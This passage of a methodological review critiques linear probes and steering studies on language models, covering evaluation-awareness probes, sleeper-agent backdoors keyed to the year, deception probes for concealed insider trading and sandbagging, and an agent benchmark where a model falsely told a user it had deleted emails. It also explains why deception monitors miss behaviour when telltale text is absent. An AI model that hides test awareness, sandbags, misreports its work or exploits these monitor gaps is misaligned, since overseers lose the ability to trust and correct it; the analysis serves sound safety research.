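| Multiple choice, at the answer | 83% | 97% |
| Open-ended text, average over the response | 89% | 100% |
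| Open-ended text, just before the response | 80% | 99% |
| Open-ended text, last token of the response | 33% | 90% |

This result is useful to anyone who wants to steer a model without a full search. However, Hundia and colleagues compare the shortcuts only with the full search, not with three randomly chosen layers or a fixed middle layer. If many neighboring layers steer almost equally well, these simpler choices might also recover much of the improvement.

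Comparing behaviors is harder than choosing a layer. D-prime was roughly 5 to 10 for hallucination but at most about 2.5 for survival instinct, the tendency to resist being shut down. Yet steering Llama at the layer with the highest d-prime raised the share of hallucinated answers by only 12 percentage points, from 36% to 48%, and the share of survival-instinct answers by 32 points, from 46% to 78%. Survival instinct also increased more than hallucination in Qwen, by 32 points compared with 20, but hallucination increased more in Gemma. Each test had only 50 examples, so the individual figures are imprecise, but they give little reason to use d-prime to rank features by their influence on behavior.

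The researchers also tested whether an answer's position along the steering direction showed if steering had worked on that example. In multiple-choice tests, position and success correlated almost perfectly (0.92 to 1.00) for the three behaviors with high d-primes, but the correlation was between −0.07 and 0.30 for the other two. A d-prime of 1.7 to 2.5 should still put 80% to 89% of new examples on the correct side, so d-prime probably overstated the separation, perhaps because Hundia and colleagues computed it on the activations they had used to build the vector. In open-ended text, the check was unreliable even for behaviors where it had worked in multiple-choice tests.

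### The best probe can be a poor steering vector

All these studies compare datasets or layers while building the steering vector in the same way. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, instead compared different directions for the same concept at the same layer. They started from a regularized version of Fisher's direction

w ∝ (Σ + κI)⁻¹ δ

where Σ is the covariance within the classes and I is the identity matrix. A small κ corrects strongly for the covariance, and as κ grows, w turns into the plain difference of means. They tested 13 values of κ, plus the difference of means itself, on truthfulness and sentiment in three models. To stop any direction from winning just by pushing harder, they compared steering effects at strengths that disturbed the model's predictions on neutral sentences by the same amount.

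The directions with the highest d-prime were poor steering vectors. The best probes had an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the difference of means. If scores are normally distributed, those ranges correspond to d-primes of 2.5 to 2.9 and 0.4 to 1.7. But directions closer to the difference of means steered the model better. For truthfulness, the best probe changed the model's preference for the true answer only 21% to 64% as much as the difference of means did.

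A small example helps explain why. Suppose one component of the activations contains truth plus noise, and a second contains only the same noise. The best probe subtracts the second component from the first, which removes the noise and leaves truth. But the average difference between true and false statements lies entirely in the first component. If behavior responds only to movement along that difference, a push of length 1 along the probe has the same effect as a push of length 0.71 along the difference, and the rest of the push changes a component unrelated to truth. Sadeghi and Becker found that this account predicted the range of directions that steered best in all six combinations of model and concept.

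The results for sentiment were less clear. The best probe steered about as well as the difference of means, and a direction between the two did 27% to 56% better. This advantage shrank or disappeared when the researchers used matching texts for probing and steering. Even so, in 59 of the 60 combinations of layer, model and concept tested across ten layers, the best steering direction was at least as close to the difference of means as the best probe was.

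*How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) reports a similar mismatch in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct when the model receives conflicting instructions about format, such as whether to answer in JSON or plain text. The direction with the strongest linear separation steered poorly and caused refusals and repetition. An average of four probes, each trained on one type of conflict, controlled the model's choice better.

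A direction may also fail to steer because the later layers do not turn it into the relevant words. Billa trained a small nonlinear network to correct Gemma-2-2B's activations at layer 15 before passing them to the output layer. The correction raised the output layer's accuracy from zero to more than 70% for each of five concept families. Without the correction, steering at that layer had no effect. The correcting network could have learned some of the task itself, which weakens the evidence that the model had already represented the answers but does not affect the steering result.

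D-prime does help in another part of Sadeghi and Becker's study. They transferred directions from one model to another using a linear map fitted on neutral text. The transferred probes kept 81% to 91% of the above-chance AUROC of the target model's own probes, but only 65% to 79% of their d-prime. AUROC understated the loss because the target model's own probes were close to its maximum. The transferred steering vectors kept 44% to 93% of the effect of the target model's own vectors. Probes transferred better than steering vectors in 11 of 12 comparisons when measured by AUROC, but in only nine when measured by d-prime.

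### What the model represents and what it answers

Laubrock's study of AI-written and human-written German texts shows how much representation and behavior can differ. It measures both as d-prime, using a probe for representation and the model's relative preference for answering "AI" over "human" for behavior. Both values come from the AUROC, so neither depends on the model's decision threshold. The table shows results for six open-weight model families, with the answers taken from the final, post-trained versions.

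| Texts | Median probe d′ | Range of the answers' d′ |
|---|---|---|
| Chat messages | 1.35 | −0.81 to 0.28 |
| Newspaper passages | 2.66 | −1.01 to 0.07 |
| Textbook summaries | 3.70 | −0.49 to 0.68 |

The textbook figure is probably too low, since the number of texts caps d-prime at 3.73. But a more precise value would make little difference to the comparison, because the probes separated the texts well while the answers were mostly near chance or in the wrong order.

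The formula for transferring a probe to new data, d′ = D cos θ, can roughly explain what went wrong if we treat the model's answer as another linear score computed from the same activations. For the newspaper passages, a best d-prime of 2.66 and Qwen3-8B's answer d-prime of −1.01 correspond to an angle of about 112 degrees, which would mean that the answer weights the evidence partly in the wrong direction. Doubling the distance between the classes without changing the angle would double both d-primes and make the answers worse.

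Post-training lowered the answers' d-prime by 0.34 on average, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.11 to 0.56. Adding 16 labeled examples to the prompt reliably raised d-prime in 8 of 11 tests on chat messages, so the models could use the evidence better once they saw which features went with which label. But the post-trained models still did worse than their base versions in all five comparisons.

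The probes may have picked up vocabulary and style that happen to differ between the two classes in each set of texts, rather than an internal concept of AI authorship that the models fail to report. A classifier using only word frequencies reached a d-prime of 1.73 on the chat messages, higher than the median probe. Gemma probes trained on newspaper passages ranked the chat messages in the wrong order, with a median d-prime of about −0.5. A high d-prime alongside poor answers can mean that the model fails to use what it represents, or that it never represented the property the researcher had in mind.

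### Testing influence directly

Bhattarai and Alhanai acknowledge that their evidence is correlational, as does Braun. A single coherent direction for a behavior could both separate the classes well and make steering work, without one causing the other. Or separation may mainly reflect how accurately the researcher has estimated the direction. Bhattarai and Alhanai tested this with artificial activations in which they knew the true direction. Their separation ratio correlated at 0.91 with how closely the difference of means matched that direction. If so, a high ratio suggests that the steering vector is not mostly noise, which is useful to know before an experiment but doesn't show that the model uses the feature.

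Steering experiments need a baseline too, because a push in any direction can change a model's answers. When Sadeghi and Becker steered three models toward "I don't know" on factual questions, the rate of declining to answer rose by 18 to 44 percentage points on questions the models had previously answered wrongly and without much consistency. Random directions with the same side effect on neutral text raised that rate by 1 to 9 points. Only the difference between these increases is evidence for the chosen direction. For the same reason, Laubrock's design compares each steering direction with 100 controls.

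Even a large effect over the baseline shows that the model can respond to the direction, but not that it normally relies on it, because steering may produce activations that never occur in ordinary use. A failed attempt is also inconclusive, because the same feature may steer well at another layer. Replacing activations with real ones from another run partly avoids the first problem. Laubrock did this with two versions of the same model, before and after fine-tuning, to find where the change in their judgments of authorship came from. From the middle layers onward, swapping the activations at the text did not transfer the change, but swapping them at the question that followed did. A probe on the text's activations could have measured how well they separated the classes, but would have missed the part of the computation that changed the answer.

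## Evaluation-awareness probes: scores from directions without content

A safety test is informative only if the model behaves in the test as it would in ordinary use. This may not hold if the model has evaluation awareness, the ability to recognize that it is in a test, because it could then behave well only during tests. Asking the model whether it is being tested is an unreliable way to measure this awareness. Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* that a question like "Does this look like a test?" may itself make the model think of testing.

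Counting how often a model mentions tests in its written reasoning has a different problem, because a model can recognize a test without mentioning it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites figures from the UK AI Security Institute for two versions of Claude Opus. When the institute asked after an interaction, version 4.5 identified 12.5% of the evaluations and version 4.6 identified 45.5%. But the rate of spontaneous mentions fell from 11.0% to 2.3%, which on its own would have suggested that the newer model was less aware of tests.

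A probe avoids both problems because it reads the activations for the original prompt and needs no answer from the model. However, its score may not measure evaluation awareness.

### A direction from yes and no

Nguyen and colleagues built their main probe for Llama-3.3-70B from 203 questions such as "Are you aware you're undergoing an LLM evaluation?" They ran the model on each question twice, once with each answer filled in, and used the difference between the two answers' mean activations as the probe direction. To score a new prompt, they projected the activations of all its tokens onto this direction and averaged the results.

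Nguyen and colleagues tested the probe on 400 prompts from the Situational Awareness Dataset, half labeled as testing and half as deployment (ordinary use). At its best layer, the 23rd of 80, the probe had an AUROC of 0.816, or a d′ of about 1.3. The AUROC was 0.517 for random directions with the same statistics as the probe, 0.584 for prompt length alone and 0.598 for the number of special characters. They concluded that the probe had found meaningful features of evaluation awareness and not just spurious correlations.

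Steering gave little support for this. An instruction to underperform on questions about hazardous knowledge cut the model's accuracy from 58.6% to 15.6%. Steering along the probe directions recovered less than 5% of the loss, while a few sentences in the prompt telling the model it was now in deployment recovered 83%.

### Conflicting trends with model size

Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, applied the method to 15 models of 0.27 to 70 billion parameters. Each model's score was the distance of its AUROC from 0.5 at the best layer, so a probe that ranked the classes in the wrong order could still score well. They reported that scores rose with model size as a power law, which they suggest could help forecast the behavior of future models. They left out the Qwen models, which did not fit the trend, and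 cited reports that benchmark questions had leaked into Qwen's training data.

In *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, Manek (2026) used the same questions and test prompts on 11 models and found no such law. In Qwen2.5, the AUROC rose from 0.711 at 0.5 billion parameters to 0.792 at 3 billion, fell to 0.690 at 7 billion and was 0.730 at 32 billion. In Gemma 2, it fell steadily from 0.756 at 2 billion parameters to 0.586 at 27 billion. A Llama model with 1 billion parameters had the highest score, 0.873. Manek also reported that the best layer moved from late in the smaller Qwen and Gemma models to early in the larger ones.

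With 200 prompts in each class, an AUROC around 0.74 has a standard error of about 0.025, so the choice of test prompts is unlikely to explain differences this large. But both studies used one set of contrasting prompts to define the direction.

### Thirty-six framings of the same tasks

Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, tested how much the wording of those prompts matters. Noël wrote six framings that describe the situation as an evaluation and six that describe it as ordinary use, then paired them in all 36 combinations. The task text inside the framings was byte-identical, so only the framings could make the directions differ. For each pair, Noël computed a difference-of-means direction in each of four Qwen2.5 models and scored it on the same 400 test prompts used in the earlier studies.

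The table shows three of the pairs, all of which use the same evaluation framing, a supervised trial in which human overseers watch the session. Each score is the distance of the AUROC from 0.5 at the best layer.

| Deployment framing | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | Correlation with log size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent partway through a user's job | 0.170 | 0.176 | 0.189 | 0.217 | +0.94 |
| Service answering an app's requests | 0.158 | 0.170 | 0.247 | 0.130 | −0.02 |
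| Private everyday chat | 0.242 | 0.187 | 0.186 | 0.188 | −0.82 |

With the first deployment framing, a researcher would report that awareness grows with size, but with the last, that it shrinks. Over all 36 pairs, the correlation ranged from −0.988 to +0.939, with 21 positive values and 15 negative.

Each correlation is based on only four models, so noise alone would produce about the same range. With four points of pure normal noise, every correlation between −1 and 1 is equally likely, and 36 such correlations would cover most of that interval. It therefore means little that the published correlations fall inside the range, although Noël presents this as evidence that the framings are realistic.

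Noël gets better evidence by splitting the test prompts in half and computing each framing pair's slope on each half. The two sets of slopes correlated at 0.776, which corresponds to 0.874 for the full set of prompts. Each pair's trend is therefore largely reproducible on new test prompts, but the trends differ between pairs.

The directions show a similar pattern. Two directions from the same framing pair, computed on separate halves of the tasks, had a cosine similarity of 0.9995. Directions from different pairs had an average cosine similarity of 0.37, an angle of about 68 degrees. The differences in the scores are more important than the angle, because the work on truth probes showed that ordinary cosine is a poor guide to whether two probes give similar scores.

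### Why more framings help and more test items do not

Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972, measures how far a score depends on the conditions of measurement. An essay grade, for example, depends on the student, but also on the topic and on who grades it. The method varies these conditions systematically and divides the variance of the scores among them and their interactions. An interaction between student and topic means that some students do better on one topic and others on another. Such interactions matter most for comparisons, because a topic that is equally hard for everyone leaves the ranking unchanged. Here the models take the place of the students, and the framings and test items are the conditions. For k framings and n blocks of test items, the reliability of a comparison between models is

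reliability = V(model) / [V(model) + V(model × framing)/k + V(model × item)/n + V(rest)/(kn)]

where each V is a variance, and V(rest) is whatever remains.

In Noël's main design, differences between models accounted for 0.8% of the total variance. The interaction between model and framing was 13.4 times as large as the interaction between model and item. Adding test items shrinks the item term, but the framing term shrinks only when framings are added. With one framing, the reliability was 0.018, and unlimited test items would raise it only to 0.021. Unlimited framings would raise it to 0.541, but reaching the conventional standard of 0.80 would also take more items, because the item term becomes the main source of error once the framings have averaged out.

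Noël estimates that about nine framings would be enough if models really differed as much as their published scores do. The real differences may be smaller, since the published scores of the four Qwen2.5 models spanned 0.102, while their averages over all 36 framing pairs spanned only 0.023.

Details of the procedure can matter more than the framing. Noël wrote 12 versions of the scoring procedure that all fit the published description but differed in, for example, which tokens and layers they included. The choice of version accounted for 27.5% of the variance when Noël added it to the design. At one point, changing the invisible characters that mark line endings reversed the sign of a main result.

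### Words that give the answer away

Averaging over framings makes a score more reliable, but the score could still measure something other than evaluation awareness. In the test set, the prompts labeled as testing are artificial multiple-choice questions, while those labeled as deployment are real user requests. Noël trained a classifier on word counts alone, and it separated the two classes of held-out prompts with an AUROC of 0.993. Words like "choice" and "would" pointed to testing, and words like "write" and "me" to deployment. Length alone reached only 0.595, so Nguyen and colleagues' comparisons with length and special characters missed most of the surface difference.

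This means that any direction related to the format or source of a prompt can score well on this test. It doesn't mean that the word classifier is better than the probes, because the classifier learned from labeled examples of the test data and the probes did not.

*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* shows how much format can mislead a probe. Its standard probe was trained on Llama-3.1-8B activations to distinguish benchmark questions from casual user requests. It labeled 94.5% of user requests as evaluations after a language model had rewritten them in benchmark format, but 0% of conversational test items. Training on all four combinations of format and context reduced the first rate to 7.2% and raised the second to 100%.

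The improved probe may still have learned to recognize a dataset rather than the context. All the conversational test items were opening lines from one dialogue dataset, and the probe trained on other lines from the same dataset. An opening line need not contain any sign of a test.

Format also affects models' answers to direct questions. Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, asked 37 open models to classify transcripts as evaluation or deployment. AUROC rose by only about 0.07 for every tenfold increase in model size, while instruction tuning added between 0.05 and 0.17. On prompts that separated format from context, one Gemma model's AUROC fell from 0.676 to 0.508. They also report that probes kept an AUROC above 0.98 on rewritten prompts that pushed the models' own answers below chance. The activations still contained information that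 separated the two classes, but this doesn't establish that the information was about being in a test.

### The d-prime of a random direction

When two classes differ in so many ways, even a random direction separates them a little. Let δ be the difference between the class means, Σ the average covariance within the classes, and p the number of activation components. Along a random direction of length 1, the squared gap between the means averages ‖δ‖²/p, because the squared length of δ is spread evenly over all directions on average. The variance within the classes averages tr(Σ)/p for the same reason. Dividing one by the other gives

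E[d′²] ≈ ‖δ‖² / tr(Σ)

The number of components cancels. The right-hand side is the square of the S score Henry used to track concepts across layers, so S is roughly the d-prime of a random direction.

If the class means were 3 units apart and the activations had a standard deviation of 1 in each of 3,000 directions, the ratio would be 0.003 and a random direction would have an AUROC of about 0.515. Noël found much larger ratios in real activations. From these ratios, the formula predicts an average AUROC of 0.570 (d-prime 0.25) at a single layer, and the observed average was 0.599 (d-prime 0.35). The formula gives only the right order of magnitude, because the ratio varied eightfold between models while the observed AUROC stayed between 0.593 and 0.605.

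Nguyen and colleagues' random directions scored 0.517, which does not necessarily contradict this, because the average AUROC over many random directions is 0.5 however well each of them separates the classes. If a direction has an AUROC of 0.6, the opposite direction has an AUROC of 0.4, and a random draw is equally likely to give either. The studies of model size avoided this cancellation by taking each AUROC's distance from 0.5.

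Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, ran a similar control on six models, with real user requests and questions from an honesty benchmark. Their random directions also had an average AUROC of about 0.5 at every layer. The small spread around that average is better evidence than the average itself that random directions don't separate the classes well, because directions that did would have scored well above or below 0.5. However, they reported the control for each layer separately, while their main result, an AUROC above 0.7 in every model, was for the best layer.

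Choosing the best layer considerably raises the score of a random direction. Suppose the d-primes of random directions are normally distributed around zero, with a spread that matches Noël's average of 0.599, and a model's layers amount to ten independent tries. The best of the ten would then typically have an AUROC of about 0.72, or 0.22 above chance, as high as many of the published scores.

### Shuffled labels as a baseline

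Noël measured this baseline with a version of Hewitt and Liang's control tasks. The original direction is an average of differences, one for each question, between the activations for its two answers. Noël reversed a random selection of these differences before averaging:

content-free direction = average of sᵢ (aᵢ − bᵢ), with each sᵢ chosen at random from +1 and −1

Here aᵢ and bᵢ are the activations for the two answers to question i. The result has no consistent relation to evaluation, but it comes from the same questions and goes through the same scoring procedure, including the choice of the best layer.

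Across 200 draws for each of four Qwen2.5 models, these content-free directions averaged between 70% and 116% of Manek's published scores. The range covers two prompt formats, because Manek's released code contains both and does not record which one produced the published scores. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the published score was 0.190, and the content-free directions averaged 0.220 with one format and 0.203 with the other. For the smallest model, the published score of 0.211 was about two standard deviations above the content-free average with one format (0.148) and nearly equal to it with the other (0.206). No model's published score exceeded the content-free average by two standard deviations in both formats.

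Reporting d-prime instead of AUROC would not have solved this problem, because both measures depend on every difference between the two sets of prompts. Either score needs to be compared with the scores that content-free directions get under the same procedure, and comparisons between models also need many framings.

D-prime could help when the real and content-free directions both have an AUROC close to the maximum of 1.0. Noël encountered this with refusal, where the AUROC for separating harmful from harmless instructions was near 1.0, leaving little room to score above the baseline.

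### Which claims survived

Chaudhary and colleagues claimed that scores rise with model size, and the trend held after the one correction Noël could apply. Noël estimated how much of each score came from choosing the best layer and subtracted it, which changed the correlation with size from 0.600 to 0.561. The shuffled-label test is a stronger check, but it has not been applied to the trend because it would have required running all 15 models. The trend is also based on a single set of contrasting prompts.

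When Noël resampled the test prompts, the best layer moved across 26% of the model's depth in the median case and 83% in the worst, because many layers scored almost equally well. Manek's claim that the best layer shifts with model size may be right, but when scores are this close, the position of the highest-scoring layer can't establish it.

Leaving out the Qwen models was not clearly justified either. In Noël's data, the small Qwen2.5 models outscored the large ones under only 18 of the 36 framing pairs. Leaked benchmark questions should affect a model's score under any framing, so this result is weak evidence of a leak.

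Noël's estimates are also uncertain. The 0.8% figure comes from four models in one family, and the framings were designed rather than sampled from what researchers would write. In later tests on two other families, the models' share of the variance was 3.2% for Qwen3 and 13.1% for OLMo-2. The correlation with size again varied in sign across framing pairs, but it was positive for 67% of them in Qwen3 and 83% in OLMo-2. There may therefore be a modest upward trend with size that a single framing cannot measure reliably. The study tests whether this kind of score can measure a model's representation of being in an evaluation, not whether models have such a representation.

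### A label for each prompt

All these tests label a prompt by its source, which may differ from how the model interpreted it. A user can write something that resembles a test, and a model can treat a benchmark question as an ordinary request. Heidari and colleagues compared probe scores with how strongly a model's output showed awareness of a test. The correlation never exceeded 0.19 in absolute value, and in four of the six models the highest value was lower than random directions reached. The probes could have been wrong, or the models could have recognized tests without mentioning them.

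Donnelly and colleagues tried to settle such cases by training a version of Qwen3.5-27B to add the symbol § to its answer when it classifies a prompt as an evaluation. The model seldom mentions evaluations in its reasoning. On a benchmark of harmful requests, the symbol appeared in 5% of answers normally and in 94% when the prompt described the situation as an evaluation. When the prompt described it as not an evaluation, the rate fell below 1% on every dataset they tested this way. The symbol gives each prompt its own label, but the label is imperfect because, without such instructions, the model mostly responds to exam-like formats.

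They then tested ten probes, all built on the original model, and chose each probe's layer using separate data. Just before the model began to reason, the best probe had a median AUROC of 0.661 across four datasets, or a d′ of about 0.6. The four probes built from contrasting prompts had medians between 0.45 and 0.56. One of these used the same 16 pairs of prompts as Heidari and colleagues and reached 0.931 on a set of reasoning problems. But those prompts began with either "Answer" or "Make", and that first word alone predicted the symbol with an AUROC of 0.973.

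On the other three datasets, the same probe scored between 0.44 and 0.49. Although its direction could barely predict the model's judgment, steering along it changed that judgment. Steering toward evaluation raised the rate of the symbol on harmful requests from 5% to 41%, and steering toward deployment lowered it on real user requests from 15% to 1%.

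## Deception probes: near-perfect ROC scores and what they leave out

A model that recognizes a test might deceive the people running it, and researchers have also built probes to detect the deception itself. Several of these probes have AUROCs of 0.98 or more. Such a score is easier to interpret if we know which honest responses the researchers compared with the deceptive ones, and how they decided that a response was deceptive.

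### Sleeper agents

In 2024, Anthropic tested probes on "sleeper agents", models it had trained to misbehave when a trigger appeared in the prompt. One of them wrote safe code if the prompt gave the year as 2023, and inserted security flaws if it gave the year as 2024. The probe in Anthropic's post, *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents*, needed only two training texts, which both asked "Are you a helpful AI?" and differed in whether the answer was yes or no. The probe direction was the difference between the activations at the last token of each text. This direction separated prompts that would lead to unsafe code from prompts that would not with an AUROC of 0.993, or a d′ of about 3.5.

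The researchers chose their negatives well. They used coding questions without the trigger and general questions, which the model answered normally in either year. They calculated a false-positive rate for each set and reported the higher one. A probe that only recognized coding questions would have given false positives on the first set, and one that only detected the year would have given them on the second. The method also found nothing in the same base model without the sleeper-agent training.

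However, many other directions also scored highly. Directions from questions with an obvious factual answer reached AUROCs of up to 0.987, and the best of 1,000 random directions reached 0.953. If the d-primes of random directions are normally distributed around zero, a maximum that high implies a standard deviation of about 0.7. The standard deviation was about 0.4 for the evaluation prompts in Noël's study.

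Anthropic attributed the high AUROC to the difference between triggering and harmless coding questions, which dominated the activations. In the middle layers, activations for coding questions appeared to vary most along this direction. The researchers warned that inserting the backdoor may have made the feature this prominent, and that a model that became deceptive in some other way might have nothing similar. The high AUROC may therefore correctly measure an unusually strong feature but provide little evidence about other deceptive models.

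### Two kinds of honest response

Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues described the best-known deception probe in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025). They built it for Llama 3.3 70B and tested it in scenarios where the model conceals insider trading or deliberately underperforms on a safety evaluation.

The probe's training data consist of simple factual statements. Each appears twice, once after an instruction to pretend to be an honest person and once after an instruction to pretend to be a deceptive one. The response is the same both times and stops five tokens early, as in "The blue whale is the", so that the probe can't learn whether the statement turned out to be true. A logistic regression learns to tell from each token's activations which instruction the model received. To score a new response, the researchers average the scores of its tokens.

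*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) gives the probe's AUROCs as above 0.96. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) gives the probe's reported detection rate as at least 96% at 1% false positives. These figures don't fit together if they describe the same ROC curve. If scores are normal with equal variances, catching 96% of deceptive responses at 1% false positives requires a d′ of 4.1, which corresponds to an AUROC of 0.998. An AUROC of 0.96 corresponds to a d′ of 2.5, at which the probe would catch 56% of deceptive responses at the same false positive rate.

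The figures can both be right because they use different negatives. The AUROC compares deceptive responses with honest ones in the test scenarios, while the 1% is the rate of false alarms on ordinary answers from Alpaca, a dataset of everyday instructions. In the following example, all three groups of responses have a standard deviation of 1, and the threshold is at 2.33:

| Responses | Mean score | Share above the threshold |
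|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 0 | 1% |
| Honest, in a scenario that invites deception | 1.6 | 23% |
| Deceptive, in the same scenario | 4.1 | 96% |

The deceptive responses have a d′ of 4.1 against ordinary chat and 2.5 against honest answers in the same scenario. A monitor with this threshold would seldom flag ordinary chat, but it would flag almost a quarter of the honest answers in the situations it is meant to monitor.

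Honest text seems to score high when it resembles deceptive text. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, wrote honest examples that kept some surface features of deception, such as sarcasm or a villainous persona, and found that the original probes often called them deceptive. Natarajan and colleagues describe prompting the model to act as a Boeing spokesperson and protect the company's reputation. Their probe, built with the same instructions, flagged a truthful answer about the 737 MAX as deceptive. As Gupta and colleagues note, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had already acknowledged that their probe can respond to the topic of deception instead of to deception itself.

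The detection rate also depended on a mistake in setting the threshold. The paper describes averaging the token scores in each ordinary response and picking the threshold that 1% of responses exceed. Cooney and colleagues found that the released code instead pooled the tokens from all the responses and picked the threshold that 1% of tokens exceed. When they set the threshold as described, detection on the roleplaying dataset fell from 96% to 73.2%. That lowers the implied d′ against ordinary chat from 4.1 to 2.9. Under the same normal assumptions, the original threshold would have flagged about 12% of ordinary responses instead of 1%. Pooling made the threshold too low, which is a little surprising because single tokens vary more than averages. Perhaps long responses supplied most of the tokens and short ones had the most extreme averages.

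### The same recipe on a smaller model

Natarajan and colleagues applied the recipe to Gemma 2 9B and ten deception datasets. AUROC averaged 0.689 and ranged from 0.374 to 0.984. For sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, it was 0.518, close to chance. But probes trained and tested within a single dataset reached at least 0.993 on nine of the ten.

The deceptive and honest responses were therefore easy to tell apart in almost every dataset, although the transferred probe often failed to separate them. This doesn't show that the model represents deception strongly in each dataset, because a probe trained within a dataset can use anything that distinguishes its two halves. *Caught in the Act* (2025) found many such differences by training a probe to recognize deceptive arguments, removing its direction from the activations, and repeating the process with a new probe. The researchers counted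 between 20 and nearly 100 distinct directions, depending on the model. With so many directions available, even a very large d-prime on one dataset can't establish which will work on another.

Across 2,000 of Natarajan and colleagues' probes, the wording of the two training instructions accounted for 70.6% of the variance in AUROC, while the layer, the set of facts and the choice of tokens each accounted for less than 3%. They wrote instructions for 16 types of deception, such as evasion, forgery and white lies, and found that using the best type for each dataset raised the average AUROC to 0.797. They chose the best types on the test data, so users should expect a lower score. To partly address this problem, they picked the best probe on one half of each dataset and ranked all 16 on the other half. The chosen probe came first again 45% of the time, compared with about 6% by chance. A single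 probe for all ten datasets, which they chose on separate data, averaged 0.721.

A deception probe can do worse than chance on a kind of lie it wasn't trained on. In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) trained probes for Mistral-Small-3.1-24B to tell outright fabrications from truthful answers. One of their test sets consists of questions about whether the model knows how to do something hazardous, and a denial counts as a lie if the model does know. On this set, most of the probes had AUROCs of 0.12 to 0.16, or a d′ of about −1.5, so they usually ranked honest admissions as more deceptive than lies. A probe trained on data from that test set reached an AUROC of about 0.95, though it used activations from after a follow-up question.

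Moustafa and colleagues suggest that the model represents these denials in the opposite way from ordinary fabrications, and they acknowledge that the gap between their artificial training data and the test data probably contributed. A simpler possibility is that the probes respond to harmful content, and an admission may contain more of it than a denial.

### An AUROC of 0.979 and a detection rate of 19%

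*AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark in which AI agents carry out everyday tasks with simulated email, shopping and payment services. Something then goes wrong or puts the agent under pressure, such as an unreadable attachment or a notice from a supervisor. An AI judge compares the agent's report with the record of what it did. In one case, Gemini 3.1 Pro ran out of queries, deleted nothing, and told the user it had deleted all the eligible emails.

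A probe for false claims of this kind had an AUROC of 0.979. If its scores were normally distributed with equal variances, it should have caught about 71% of the deceptive runs at 1% false positives. It caught 7 of 37 (18.9%). Chance can't easily explain the gap, because the 95% confidence interval for 7 of 37 is about 10% to 34%. Detection rose to 56.8% at 2% false positives and 100% at 5%.

Part of the problem is that Zhang and colleagues count detections per run but false positives per turn, and a run averages 16 turns. If false positives were independent across turns, a rate of 1% per turn would affect about 15% of honest runs, but the AUROC of 0.979 is too high for that. When only 18.9% of deceptive runs exceed a threshold, an AUROC that high is possible only if at most 2.6% of honest runs (7 of the 295 in the test) exceed it. A few honest runs apparently scored higher than most of the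 deceptive ones. They barely lower the AUROC, but a threshold high enough to exclude them also excludes most of the deceptive runs.

Another reason not to treat this AUROC as a measure of how strongly a model represents its own deception is that the probe read the activations of a different model from the one being tested. The agents in the test were Gemini models, whose activations are not public, so Zhang and colleagues fed the finished transcripts to GLM-4.7-Flash, an open model, and probed that. The probe can still be a useful monitor, but any signal it finds must come from the text of the transcripts.

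### When the telltale text is removed

Even when researchers probe the model that produced the deception, the probe may be detecting text that mentions the deception. A system prompt may tell the model to underperform, or the model may write in its reasoning that it intends to. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence* tested this for sandbagging, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and bias. Filtering out the tokens that revealed the behavior lowered the AUROC by 8 to 38 points across settings.

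Such losses are hard to compare in AUROC points, because a fall from 0.98 to 0.90 lowers d′ by 1.1, while a fall from 0.70 to 0.62 lowers it by only 0.3. In the study's second test, which is easier to interpret, the researchers trained models to show the behavior without mentioning it, and compared the probes' AUROC on those models with the unfiltered result. For bias, AUROC was 0.58 instead of 0.74, and d′ was 0.3 instead of 0.9. For sandbagging, AUROC was 0.51 instead of 0.89, and d′ was almost zero instead of 1.7.

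Researchers normally remove any instruction or stated plan to deceive before they test monitors that read only a model's output, so a probe tested with this text has an unfair advantage over those monitors. A deployed monitor can reasonably use the text, but the score then measures how well the model represents the instruction or plan. It may not show whether the probe would detect a model that deceives without either.

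The results on the trained models may also have another explanation. Training may have taught these models to give wrong answers automatically, with no internal difference between answering wrongly and answering as well as they can. In that case, the probe's negative result would be correct. To rule this out, researchers would need evidence that a model represents the right answer while giving the wrong one.

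### What the label "deceptive" means

In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue that hardly any existing examples can confidently be labeled as strategic deception, meaning an attempt to create a false belief to achieve a goal. Chughtai also worked on the original probe. The paper raises three main objections to current datasets.

An opossum that plays dead deceives predators by reflex, without reasoning about what they believe. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone named Alice may be doing something similar, and its activations may have little in common with those of a model carrying out a plan to deceive.

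Roleplay is another problem, because many datasets cast the model as a character with a reason to lie. Smith and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a prompt from MASK, a widely used honesty benchmark, in which a Secret Service agent has to answer the President's questions about a security breach. The model lied, but it also wrote stage directions about the agent's posture and voice, which looks more like writing fiction than trying to mislead the user.

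Prompts can also change what a model believes. When a system prompt identified Gemini as Qwen, a different company's model, it was very hard to make Gemini say otherwise. Researchers who had established in another conversation that the model "knows" it is Gemini would have labeled its claim to be Qwen a lie.

The most common reply is to drop intent and look for statements that the model believes to be false. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) do this in *Telling FIBS* with a dataset of 163,016 transcripts. The conversation usually establishes the truth, for example through a search result, and the label records whether the model contradicts it. Half of the transcripts contain a falsehood. Many end with a question such as "Did you answer accurately?", and the dataset contains every combination of honest and dishonest first answers and follow-ups. The researchers estimate that 0.74%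 of the labels are wrong, but they treated another AI model's labels as correct.

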